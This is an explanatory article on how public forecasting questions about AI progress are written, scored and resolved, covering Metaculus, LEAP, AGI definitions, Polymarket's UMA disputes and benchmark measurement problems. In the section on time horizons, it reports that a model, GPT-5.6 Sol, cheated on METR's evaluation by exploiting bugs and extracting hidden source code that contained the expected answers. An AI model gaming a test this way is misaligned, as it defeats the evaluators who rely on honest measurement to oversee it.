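# Public forecasts of AI progress and their limits

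## How a forecasting question about AI works

Public forecasts of AI progress are estimates by volunteers, traders and survey respondents of whether, or when, AI systems will reach some capability. The method comes largely from geopolitical forecasting. In the 2010s the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence services, ran a tournament in which several research groups put the same questions to their own pools of forecasters. Most questions were about events only weeks or months away. Forecasting sites and research institutes now use the same method for AI, often over much longer periods. Someone describes a future event precisely enough for others to check whether it happened, many people assign probabilities to it, and after the deadline someone determines the outcome and scores the forecasts.

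A good forecasting question about AI, such as whether a system will reach a certain score by a certain day, has a right answer. Opinion polls look similar, but they record sentiment at one moment and generally do not aim to predict anything, as Undark's *Prediction Markets Aren't Likely to Replace Polling* (2026) points out. A poll question about how worried someone is about AI, for example, has no right answer.

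A forecasting question about AI might be "Will an AI system score 90% on test X by 31 December?" Test X is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems that developers use to compare their systems.

### Writing the question

Before the question above can be used, its wording needs to specify whether an unreleased model counts and whether a model may search the web, or try each problem ten times and keep the best answer. It also needs to specify whether the developer's own figure is sufficient and whether 89.6% rounds up.

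The resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding the outcome, have to settle such points in advance. Under the *Question writing and submission guidelines* of Metaculus, a site where anyone can forecast, question writers should define their terms, name an authoritative source, work through the edge cases and provide a fallback in case the source stops publishing. Metaculus also rejects most questions that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, which favours outcomes that someone can look up over those that need investigation.

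A tighter version might read, "Will the public leaderboard of test X show a score of at least 90.0% for any AI system at 23:59 UTC on 31 December? If the leaderboard has closed by then, the highest score in a developer's published documentation counts." This is much easier to settle, but it is narrower than the question a curious person had in mind, since a laboratory could have a system that scores 90.0% or more and not submit it.

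Metaculus recommends checking a question with the clairvoyance test, which it credits to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if someone who could see the future could say definitively whether its criteria had been met. One of Metaculus's examples of a question that fails is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" Even a clairvoyant could not answer it, because there is no agreed way to tell a goal that humans supplied from one they did not. The usual remedy is to replace the vague question with several specific ones.

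Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) note in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that if a question is ambiguous, two people with opposite views can each claim afterwards to have been right. Their panel, LEAP, asks experts, practised forecasters and the public questions about AI every month. Despite careful drafting, they had to drop one question, on the use of AI in school lessons, because so many respondents had misread it.

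LEAP belongs to the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which builds on Tetlock's work and, according to its *About FRI* page, develops forecasting tools for high-stakes decisions. One LEAP question closely resembles the invented one. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and asked for the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes four times out of five. The research organisation METR publishes the figure, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. All three groups gave medians between 3 and 4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a model with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, so only the later respondents could have known about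 that result.

### From separate probabilities to one number

Once a question opens, Metaculus strongly discourages changes to it. Participants use a slider to set a probability, which they may revise or withdraw until the closing date. If five people answer the question about test X with 10%, 25%, 30%, 40% and 70%, the crowd forecast is the median, 30%, which one extreme answer can hardly change. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight. It also hides the crowd forecast for a while after the question opens, so that the earliest answers do not influence later ones.

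On a prediction market, people trade a contract that pays a dollar if an event happens, and its current price serves as the crowd's estimate of the probability. Hindustan Times' *Gamblers Now Bet on AI Models Like Racehorses* (2025) follows a day trader, Foster McCoy, who bought contracts on Google's Gemini being the month's best AI model at around 40 cents, which implied a chance of about 40%. He sold at 87 cents, before the market had settled. He profited because other traders had come to rate Gemini's chances more highly, whether or not it went on to win.

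### Resolution

In the first days of January, an administrator checks the leaderboard and decides how the question resolves. On Metaculus, a yes-or-no question can resolve as Yes, No, Ambiguous or Annulled. If two credible sources gave different scores for the same system and nobody could establish which was correct, the question about test X would resolve as Ambiguous. If the organisers had replaced the test with a harder version in September and the criteria did not cover this, the administrator would annul the question because it no longer fit the facts, even though the facts were clear. For its most important questions, Metaculus may appoint a Resolution Council, a named person or group with authority to decide the outcome.

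Metaculus likens a question's resolution criteria to a legal contract and resolves the question by their text whenever it can. It does not score Ambiguous or Annulled questions. This is fair to the forecasters, but a track record then covers only the questions whose measurements remained usable. Because AI tests change often, those questions may not be a random selection.

### Scoring

Say that a system did reach 90%, and take two of the five forecasters: Ana, who had said 10%, and Ben, who had said 40%. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast *f* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

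Brier score = (*f* − *o*)²

Lower is better. A forecast of 50% earns 0.25 whatever happens, as Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, point out. The log score uses only *p*, the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

Log score = ln *p*

Higher scores are better here, and the maximum is zero. Some texts, including the teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), put a minus sign in front of the score and treat the result as a loss, so lower is better.

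| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, it does not | Log, event happens | Log, it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | −2.30 | −0.11 |
| Ben, 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | −0.92 | −0.51 |

Ben scores better under both rules. The rules differ mainly for forecasts near 0% or 100%. The worst possible Brier score is 1, but there is no limit to how bad a log score can be. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* compares the log scores of forecasts of 99% and 99.9%. The 99.9% forecast scores 0.009 higher if the event happens and 2.3 lower if it doesn't. Metaculus prefers log scores because this sensitivity helps it distinguish between forecasters on unlikely but consequential events.

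Both rules are "proper", meaning that people do best on average by reporting what they really believe. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. Someone who believes that the chance is *b* but reports *f* expects a score of

*b*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *b*)*f*² = *b*(1 − *b*) + (*f* − *b*)².

The first term on the right does not depend on the reported probability, and the second is zero only when *f* equals *b*. Some plausible scoring rules don't reward honesty. If a site awarded points equal to the probability given to the right answer, someone forecasting whether a fair die will land on six would average 0.72 points by honestly saying 17% and 0.80 by saying 5%.

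The tighter question about test X depends on the leaderboard at a single moment, but under the original wording, "by 31 December", the question could resolve Yes in any month and No only at the end of the year. If scores were averaged only over the days before the question resolved, a forecaster could score better by starting near 100% and lowering the forecast later. Metaculus therefore averages each person's score over the question's whole scheduled life, and counts the days after an early resolution as zero.

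### Calibration, and why one question says little

Ben may not be the better forecaster. If the true chance was 10%, Ana's forecast was exactly right, and by the formula above her expected Brier score was 0.09, against 0.18 for Ben. Ben would still beat her one time in ten, when the event happens. Over twenty independent questions like this one, he would finish ahead only if six or more of the events happened, which has a chance of roughly 1%. Metaculus calls scores on individual questions "not very informative".

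A long record can show calibration, which is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If Ana is well calibrated, about a fifth of the events to which she gave 20% should happen. Checking this takes many forecasts. With fifty forecasts at 20%, the expected count is ten, but anything from five to fifteen would be unremarkable. Calibration is also not enough by itself. A forecaster who answered every question with the same long-run average would be well calibrated but useless, which is one reason to look at Brier or log scores as well.

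Few forecasts about AI have resolved, so it is hard to check how well calibrated forecasters are on the subject. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, lists this shortage among the field's main weaknesses. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means roughly AI that matches people across most mental work.) Questions about AI in the same year are also not independent trials, since one unusually strong model can settle many of them at once.

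Rare events make forecasters' track records harder to interpret. The forecaster Nuño Sempere gives an example in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, then until it happens, people who say 2% will have a worse record than people who say almost zero. There is about an 82% chance that it does not happen within ten years, in which case the people who said almost zero will still have the better record.

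### Who the forecasters are

"The crowd" can mean three quite different sets of people, and a result about one of them does not carry over to the others.

Recruited public samples come closest to the ordinary meaning of "the public". Researchers choose whom to invite, pay them and ask them all the same questions. LEAP's sample has about 1,400 members. FRI first invited about 2,600 people who had been highly engaged in its earlier projects on an online survey platform, then sought out more Republicans over 50 and more people whose education ended with high school. It weights the answers to match the US population by age, gender, ethnicity, income, education and party. Even after weighting, the sample consists of people who finish long questionnaires. Murphy and colleagues report that the median member spent 29 minutes on each survey, about twice the longest time a large Pew panel aims for.

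Metaculus forecasters are self-selected volunteers who choose which questions to answer and return to them when they like. Most earn nothing, though tournaments offer prizes. According to Sempere, forecasting is a hobby for most of them, they do little research for each answer, and turnover is high. They are unusually interested in probabilities and, often, in AI.

Traders stake real money on their forecasts at Kalshi and Polymarket, while Manifold has run mainly on play money. Trading on AI questions reached around $20 million in August 2025, according to Hindustan Times, whose reporter met a Harvard undergraduate searching the source files of Google's apps for signs of an unreleased model. Such a person is not typical of the public. AI is a sideline for the real-money markets. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* put sports at 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's. Some traders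 are now machines. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* relays one founder's claim that his AI system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. He has a product to sell, which is a reason for caution about the claim, but if machines trade on any scale, prices no longer reflect only what humans expect. Metaculus leaves bots out of its crowd forecast by default.

Researchers compare these groups with two others. Superforecasters have proved their accuracy, mostly on geopolitical questions. Most of them finished in the top 2% of the IARPA tournament in at least one year, and the rest did very well on the public site Good Judgment Open. LEAP has 60 superforecasters. Domain experts are chosen for their knowledge of AI rather than their forecasting record. LEAP's 339 domain experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and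 119 policy specialists.

### Two claims about crowds

The case for asking the public rests on the general claim that many independent guesses, combined into one, beat the judgement of a few informed people. Each guess contains some information and some error, and the errors tend to cancel. Metaculus adds that this works only if the whole group is not biased in the same direction.

Comparing a crowd with expert forecasters rarely involves group size alone. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that in the ForecastBench data, which cover questions on many subjects, the public survey averaged 49 answers per question and the superforecasters eight. Cost also matters. In the discussion around *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, a post that compares Metaculus's whole crowd with a few of its accomplished members, the choice is between five excellent forecasters at $200 an hour and 200 strangers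 who will work for almost nothing. At those prices, the crowd might be the better purchase even if it is less accurate.

A second, opposing claim is that the wisdom of crowds fails on AI. Feedback is slow, the key concepts are vague (Sempere's colleague Misha Yagudin knew of at least five working definitions of "human-level AGI"), and some of the most important questions resolve only when it is too late to act on the answer. Sempere adds that people who learn on questions that resolve quickly may come to expect little change, which makes their forecasts accurate only until a large change happens.

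These difficulties also affect superforecasters and experts, so they do not yet show that a few informed people would do better. To show that, critics need evidence that ordinary participants share an error about AI that informed people do not make. This evidence would have to come from resolved questions that both groups answered under the same conditions. Few such questions exist, which supports the weaker claim that nobody has a long enough record of forecasting AI for anyone to say who does it best.

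## Turning "artificial general intelligence" into a question that can be resolved

People ask for the date of AGI more often than for any other AI forecast, but they define AGI in too many ways for anyone to score such a forecast as it stands. Question writers can replace the term with a list of tests, or keep it and name the people who will decide whether AGI has arrived.

### A checklist in place of the idea

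Metaculus uses lists of tests for two questions, one about "weakly general AI" and one about the "first general AI system". Each requires a single system to meet four criteria. The left column below follows an early copy of Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*. The right column follows Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, a market that copies the Metaculus rules.

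| Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge | Score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on MMLU, a benchmark of academic questions |
| Reach the 75th percentile of students (600 points in 2016) on the mathematics section of an SAT exam from about 2015–2020, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt |
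| Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from human-readable instructions, given suitable robotic hardware |

In a Turing test, judges talk to a machine and to people and try to tell which is which. In the adversarial version, the judges are told to ask difficult questions and unmask the machine. The Loebner Prize was a chatbot contest. A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret. For example, in "The cup did not fit in the box because it was too wide", "it" has to mean the cup.

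Both questions also require the system to be "unified". For example, it should be able to explain how it solved an exam problem or report its progress while playing the game. Without this rule, a developer could qualify by bundling four specialised programs.

For its question on weakly general AI, Metaculus accepts either a direct demonstration or a "confident credible statement" from the developers that an existing system meets the criteria. If people contest the claim, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote. For the question on the first general AI system, a similar committee can also resolve the question without a demonstration or a statement from the developers. The official date is the day somebody first publicly described the system and its capabilities, even if the ruling comes later. An open question could therefore resolve to a past date.

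### What current systems meet

Two of the criteria for weakly general AI look easy for current systems. Models that can solve research-level mathematics problems should have no trouble with a school exam, and they are unlikely to fail at pronoun puzzles. But the early SAT criterion also requires that the training data include fewer than ten SAT exams. Developers would find this hard to prove, because they train large models on enormous amounts of text from the web.

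A different problem with the Turing test is that researchers have lost interest in it. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* calls the test defunct. If most researchers agree, few will organise one that meets the criteria.

The Montezuma's Revenge requirement may delay the resolution of Metaculus's question on weakly general AI more than anything else. When a user opened the Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the median forecast on Metaculus was 18 October 2025. One trader bet on "no" because of the game and the rule about unified systems. The Metaculus question stayed open past that date. Current systems might still be able to learn the game, but a company with a capable model has little commercial reason to work on an old video game, so a forecast of the date has to include a guess about when somebody will try.

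In February 2025, *Forecasting AGI* (Ånestrand, 2025) compared the criteria for the first general AI system with published results. OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored 88.7% on MMLU, just short of the required average. Models have improved so much since then that they probably meet the required average, though a high average does not prove that a model reaches 75% in every subject.

The only APPS score Ånestrand reported was GPT-4's 22%. Nobody had run most of the best models on either benchmark. On another coding test, SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o3 scored 71.7% and GPT-4 scored 22.4%, so he guessed that o3 would exceed 50% on APPS. Coding systems are much stronger now, but a good result on a newer test does not formally meet a criterion that specifies an older one.

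Ånestrand thought APPS and the robotics task were the furthest from being met. Robotics now looks like the more serious obstacle. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that robotics lags behind other parts of AI. It reports that, as of February 2026, the Metaculus forecast for this question was a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033. These dates may be later partly because the question requires a robot that can assemble a model car.

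This happens because a system must meet every criterion, so the date depends on the last one met. If three criteria each have a 95% chance of being met by 2030 and the fourth has a 30% chance, the chance of meeting all four is at most 30%, however fast progress is on the other three.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, made a bet that doesn't require AI to perform every listed task. Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if AI systems can perform at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. If each task independently had an 80% chance, the chance of all ten would be about 11%, but the chance of at least eight would be about 68%. The two men still need a panel of judges to decide which tasks AI can do.

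### Asking people for a verdict

Question writers can also leave the decision to human judgement. In the LEAP survey of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation. The system is compared with human performance in 2025, so professionals who improve with the help of AI do not raise the standard. Running it may cost at most five times as much as equivalent human labour.

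This definition is much closer to what an employer or a government would want to know, but it is much harder to check, since nobody has ranked the performance of all these professionals, task by task. FRI therefore asked LEAP's respondents for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and for the year in which this would happen if it did.

The median expert gave an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

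Because of the condition, someone who held both of the experts' median views would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at only 40% (80% × 50%). If we draw a straight line between the published percentiles, the overall chance would not reach 50% until about 2057. A news report that experts expect AGI by 2050 would therefore overstate their confidence.

Even this definition varies somewhat. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's summary describes the target as the first year in which a commercial system exceeds top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This raises the standard from the 90th percentile but no longer requires AI to meet it in every occupation. Requiring every occupation has the same weakness as the checklist, because one profession that resists automation could delay AGI under the original definition even if AI had taken over most of the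 others.

An earlier FRI project left the verdict to one man. In 2022, 169 people took part in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran for four months and asked about catastrophic risks and related subjects. One question turned on whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligent machines, would affirm that AGI exists. Rose Hadshar's account of the results, written with FRI, gives these median probabilities:

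| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (27–32 people) | 1.0% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts (12–15 people) | 3.0% | 45.5% | 85.0% |
| AI experts only (5 people) | 9.0% | 46.0% | 87.0% |

Unlike a fixed list, a philosopher can take account of developments that nobody foresaw in 2022. But the forecast combines the chance that AGI exists with the chance that Bostrom recognises it and says so. He could adopt a stricter definition, or decline to use the term. He was born in 1973, so the version for 2100 also needs a rule for what happens if he is no longer alive.

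The tournament also asked when "advanced AI", defined by a checklist of tests, would arrive. The median answer was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts. If we draw a straight line between the superforecasters' answers for 2050 and 2100, the chance that Bostrom would have affirmed that AGI exists reaches 50% in about 2077. The same method gives about 2056 for the experts. The interpolation is crude and very few experts answered, but both groups seem to have expected a system to pass the tests years before Bostrom would call anything AGI.

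80,000 Hours says the tournament's checklist is the same definition that Metaculus uses, but according to Hadshar, it had Montezuma's Revenge where the Metaculus question has the model car. If robotics is the hardest part of the Metaculus list, the superforecasters had the easier target. Their median was still twenty years later than the Metaculus median, which was 2040 on 31 October 2022, when the tournament forecasts closed. Who the forecasters were apparently affected the date more than this change in the criteria did.

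### Precision against relevance

Precise criteria tend to become less relevant to what people care about. Question writers can only list tests they know of, and they choose them because passing seems to require a broader ability. Developers may then find a narrow way to pass a test, or stop using it. A definition based on ordinary work stays relevant for longer, but people can argue about nearly every word of it when the question has to be resolved.

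Manifold's market on weakly general AI by the end of 2025 had both problems. As mentioned, one trader bet "no" because of details in the Metaculus list. Under the market's own rules, the outcome depended on whether industry experts would agree that somebody had built such a system. Another user wanted to bet but rejected this criterion because they considered "industry experts" biased.

Some traders doubt that even the stricter Metaculus list is strict enough. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* stood at 76%, but too few people had traded for the figure to mean much. The market's creator will resolve it by personal judgment, based on whether he or she feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI.

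80,000 Hours explains the objection to the Metaculus criteria in more detail. The robotics task makes the test too strict for anyone interested in remote work or scientific research, which may not need hands. The test is also too lenient because it does not require a system to pursue a goal over a long period or to have new scientific insights. A system could therefore meet all four criteria and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The longest conversation in the test lasts two hours, while an employee may work on one project for months, deal with changing instructions and need to notice earlier mistakes.

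Defenders of the criteria can point to the rule about unified systems. Four such different tasks are hard to combine in one system, and a system that could do them all could probably do many others. This is a reasonable argument about how developers would have built such a system in 2020. It is weaker if a developer can give a large general model extra training on exactly the four tasks. That would produce a single system that could talk about its work, as the rule requires, but was no better at an ordinary job.

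A more persuasive defence is that the forecasts can show how expectations have changed even if the criteria don't capture AGI. As long as the criteria stay fixed, comparing forecasts over time shows that people have become more optimistic about the speed of progress. 80,000 Hours accepts that the Metaculus definition has problems but argues that the fall in the forecast since 2020 reflects a broader pattern, because every group it reviewed had shortened its estimates.

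A forecasting question about AGI works only if its criteria stay fixed. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) opened in August 2020, but its criteria include APPS, a benchmark published in 2021, so at least part of the list must have been added later. Forecasters also have to predict when the written criteria will be met rather than use their own idea of AGI. A change in the forecast may reflect news about the slowest requirement alone. An impressive robot demonstration, for example, could bring the date forward by years while providing little evidence about AI's progress in office work.

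The best support for the defence is therefore that the Metaculus forecast agrees with other groups, who answered different questions. This agreement makes the forecast fairly good evidence that opinion has changed, but much weaker evidence that a system able to do most remote jobs will exist by 2033.

### How many questions survive strict checks

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, tried to produce precise questions in bulk using AI agents that could search the web. They started with 2,500 texts, most of them news articles and the rest revenue forecasts for large companies. Agents turned these into 14,073 rough questions, and other agents added resolution criteria. Checks and the removal of duplicates left only 1,499 questions, about 11%.

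Agents marked each question on three checks, and a question needed the highest mark on all of them. The first was whether more research and better judgement would improve a forecast, which rules out coin tosses. The second was whether the terms, dates and thresholds were clear, and whether ten people who read the question and the source would broadly agree on the outcome. The third was whether an AI agent could resolve the question alone, which required a source that existed, was free to read and would still be available on the resolution date. A further agent made a quick forecast to identify questions with an obvious answer, but the researchers kept those because there were so few.

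The instructions for the drafting agents recommend the same substitution that Metaculus made for AGI. For example, an agent writing a question about a war between China and Taiwan might ask whether either side will fire more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours. "Missile" still needs a definition, but it is much easier to define than "war".

The checks seem to have worked reasonably well. Expert forecasters looked at 149 of the surviving questions and accepted about 75%. They considered 17% trivial or uninteresting and 8% ambiguous or otherwise flawed. When an expert resolved a random 100 questions by hand, three had to be annulled, one because a US government shutdown had interrupted data collection and two because the permitted sources did not publish the necessary data. The automated resolver made four errors on the same 100 questions.

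Bosse and colleagues estimate from this sample that about 4% of their questions need to be annulled, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. The sample is small, and the uncertainty range of 1.1% to 8.4% includes the Metaculus rate. The comparison is also uneven, because their questions resolved within about three months, while Metaculus includes much longer ones.

The checks did not cover whether a question's answer would matter to anyone. The researchers wanted consequential questions and chose their starting texts with that in mind, but they treated usefulness for decisions as secondary. Most questions in the final set were about regulation, public policy, markets or diplomacy, and AI was not among the set's twelve topics.

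Metaculus's question about when the first general AI system will arrive would be hard to resolve. Metaculus scheduled it to stay open until December 2199, and no regular publication will report the answer. The question requires the system to assemble a model Ferrari. If a robot builds a slightly simpler model, somebody will have to decide whether that is close enough.

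## Deciding what happened when the measurement itself is in doubt

Who decides whether a robot's model car is close enough to a Ferrari would depend on the site. On Metaculus, its staff or a Resolution Council would decide, and on Manifold, the question's author would. Kalshi rules on its own contracts, while Polymarket sends contested ones to a vote among holders of a digital token. The people who decide generally don't test AI systems themselves but rely on figures from research organisations and developers. In 2026, several important figures came in more than one version.

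### Who makes the ruling

The person who writes a question on Manifold knows what it was meant to ask and can resolve it quickly, but traders have to trust that person's judgement. Kalshi's traders have to trust the company. During the Super Bowl halftime show in February 2026, the rapper Cardi B danced and mouthed lyrics without a microphone. Kalshi and Polymarket both had contracts on whether she would perform. *It's Not On The House* (Adams, 2026), a law firm's briefing on the case, explains that Polymarket decided she had. Kalshi's rules excluded dancing without singing, but it was unclear whether she had sung, so Kalshi invoked a rule that gives it sole discretion over ambiguities. It settled the contract at the last price before trading stopped, paying 26 cents to holders of Yes and 74 cents to holders of No (Fortune, 2026). One trader who had bet on Yes complained to the US regulator,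 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), and asked for about $3,700.

Kalshi's compromise also makes it harder to check how accurate market prices are, because a Brier score requires an outcome of 1 or 0, not 0.26. The same performance would count as a Yes in Polymarket's record but would have to be left out of Kalshi's.

Polymarket uses a service called UMA to settle most of its contracts. UMA accepts a proposed outcome unless somebody objects. Polymarket sets out the steps in its documentation:

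1. Someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750. If the proposal is correct and nobody disputes it, the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. A wrong or premature proposal costs the proposer the whole bond.
2. Anyone can challenge the proposal within two hours by posting a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the contract resolves.
3. A challenge leads to a second proposal, which others can also challenge.
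4. If someone challenges the second proposal, UMA allows 24 to 48 hours for debate on the chat platform Discord. Holders of UMA's tokens then vote for about 48 hours, and those with more tokens have more weight.

A disputed resolution on Polymarket takes four to six days in total. Polymarket may clarify a contract's rules after trading has begun, but the clarification cannot change the question's "fundamental intent".

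The two-hour window helps only if someone uses it to dispute a mistake. Polymarket Guide's *The Market Resolution Process*, which explains how Polymarket came to resolve a baseball contract wrongly, notes that the system assumes someone will be available to do so. Small contracts on AI may not attract such a person. Struct's *Will any other model be the top AI model on April 24*, a copy of one contract's page, shows 35 traders and a total volume of $1,182. Few of those traders would have had enough at stake to justify risking $750 on a challenge.

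### Voters who have bet on the outcome

UMA token holders can vote on their own bets. The Wall Street Journal analysed a year of UMA votes in an article that Mint republished in May 2026. It linked at least 60% of active voters directly to Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes.

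Polymarket's spokeswoman replied that only 0.2% of its contracts go to a UMA vote and that UMA spreads authority across the market instead of giving it to a single decision-maker. James Fry, a spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA, said the foundation had never seen credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints came from a few traders who had lost money. One voter, known as Scout, openly bets on the disputes he votes on. He argued that voters with no money at stake spend at most five minutes on research, while people like him have a reason to find the right answer.

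The Journal's figures show that many voters could profit from how they vote. They don't show how often this changed a result, and a small bet by one voter wouldn't change a lopsided vote. The 0.2% figure is not very reassuring about AI contracts, because it covers all contracts, including those on sports results that anyone can look up. By May, Polymarket had had more than 1,150 disputes in 2026, more than in all of 2025.

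UMA also financially penalizes people who vote with the minority, and says this pushes voters towards the correct outcome. The penalty should work when the answer is clear, because voters can expect each other to choose it. When the evidence is divided, the safest vote is for whichever answer the largest holders seem likely to support, even if the voter thinks that answer is wrong.

### A time horizon with three values

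Suppose a forecasting site had asked in January, "Will a model's 50% time horizon exceed 24 hours by the end of 2026?" Such a question looks easy to resolve because one respected organisation, METR, publishes the number.

METR estimates a time horizon by giving a model tasks of different lengths, fitting a curve to its success rate and finding the length at which the curve crosses 50%. In June, METR (2026) tried to do this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR published three estimates:

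| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Above 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

Sol would leave the question open under METR's standard method but resolve it Yes in June under either of the others. The standard method is the easiest for an administrator to defend, because forecasters could have known about it in advance and its result fits METR's view that Sol was not far ahead of other models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the standard method's 11.3 hours is close to the result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. But METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust, so an administrator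 who chose one would be placing more confidence in it than METR did.

The estimates vary so much partly because the test has few long tasks. METR (2026) expanded the test to 228 tasks in January, 31 of them eight hours or longer. Only five are designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. A few runs can therefore move the point where the curve crosses 50% by many hours, and discarding Sol's cheating attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. The 24-hour threshold lies in the range where METR considers its results unreliable. An earlier result for Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, was "at least 16 hours", which is compatible with both Yes and No.

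If the whole confidence interval had to lie above 24 hours, the 71-hour estimate would not resolve the question Yes, because its interval starts at 13 hours. But the resolution would then depend on how many long tasks METR has as well as on how good the models are.

The question could also resolve No because nobody measured the right model. On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that it may measure a model some time after its release and may skip some releases. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that, as of 6 October, the last update logged on that page was from 8 May, before the post about Sol. It also gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, as about 12 hours. Even if time horizons doubled only every six months, the best model would reach 24 hours in August. A forecaster could predict this correctly and still score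 badly because METR published no usable figure before the deadline.

Better criteria would specify how to count cheating, state whether figures that METR calls unreliable count, and annul the question if METR publishes nothing after a certain date. Question writers could also use the 80% time horizon, as LEAP did. This was about 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, and METR has many more tasks of that length. They would still have to decide how to count cheating.

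### Two scores on the same day

The software that connects a model to a test, called a harness, can matter as much as how cheating is treated. It determines what information the model keeps from one turn to the next. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games in which an AI system has to work out the rules and goals without instructions. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model's best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

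With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for Astra. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, and the model scored at least 35 points higher with the Provider Adapter at every level. With reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 35.2% with the Standard harness and 96.7% with the Provider Adapter.

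A question about whether any AI system would score 85% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of the year would therefore resolve Yes with one harness and stay open with the other. ARC Prize, the authoritative source, published both results and plans to keep reporting both. It considers the Standard harness the fair way to compare models from different companies because all of them get the same simple interface. The other harness lets a model use the features its developer built for it, so the results are closer to what a customer would experience.

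For a forecasting question that opened before Astra's launch, the Standard result seems better if earlier scores came from the same harness. Using a result from a different harness would make part of the apparent progress come from a change in the test. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

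Contracts that rely on news reports are risky for this reason. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* grades a Polymarket contract C because the contract's rules allow several sources and give no way to choose between them. If the ARC-AGI-3 question had relied on press coverage, a referee could have found many reports of the 99.9% figure and resolved the question Yes.

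### Correcting the test

The research organisation Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. In May 2026 it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the new version of 12 June addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338 of the original 350.

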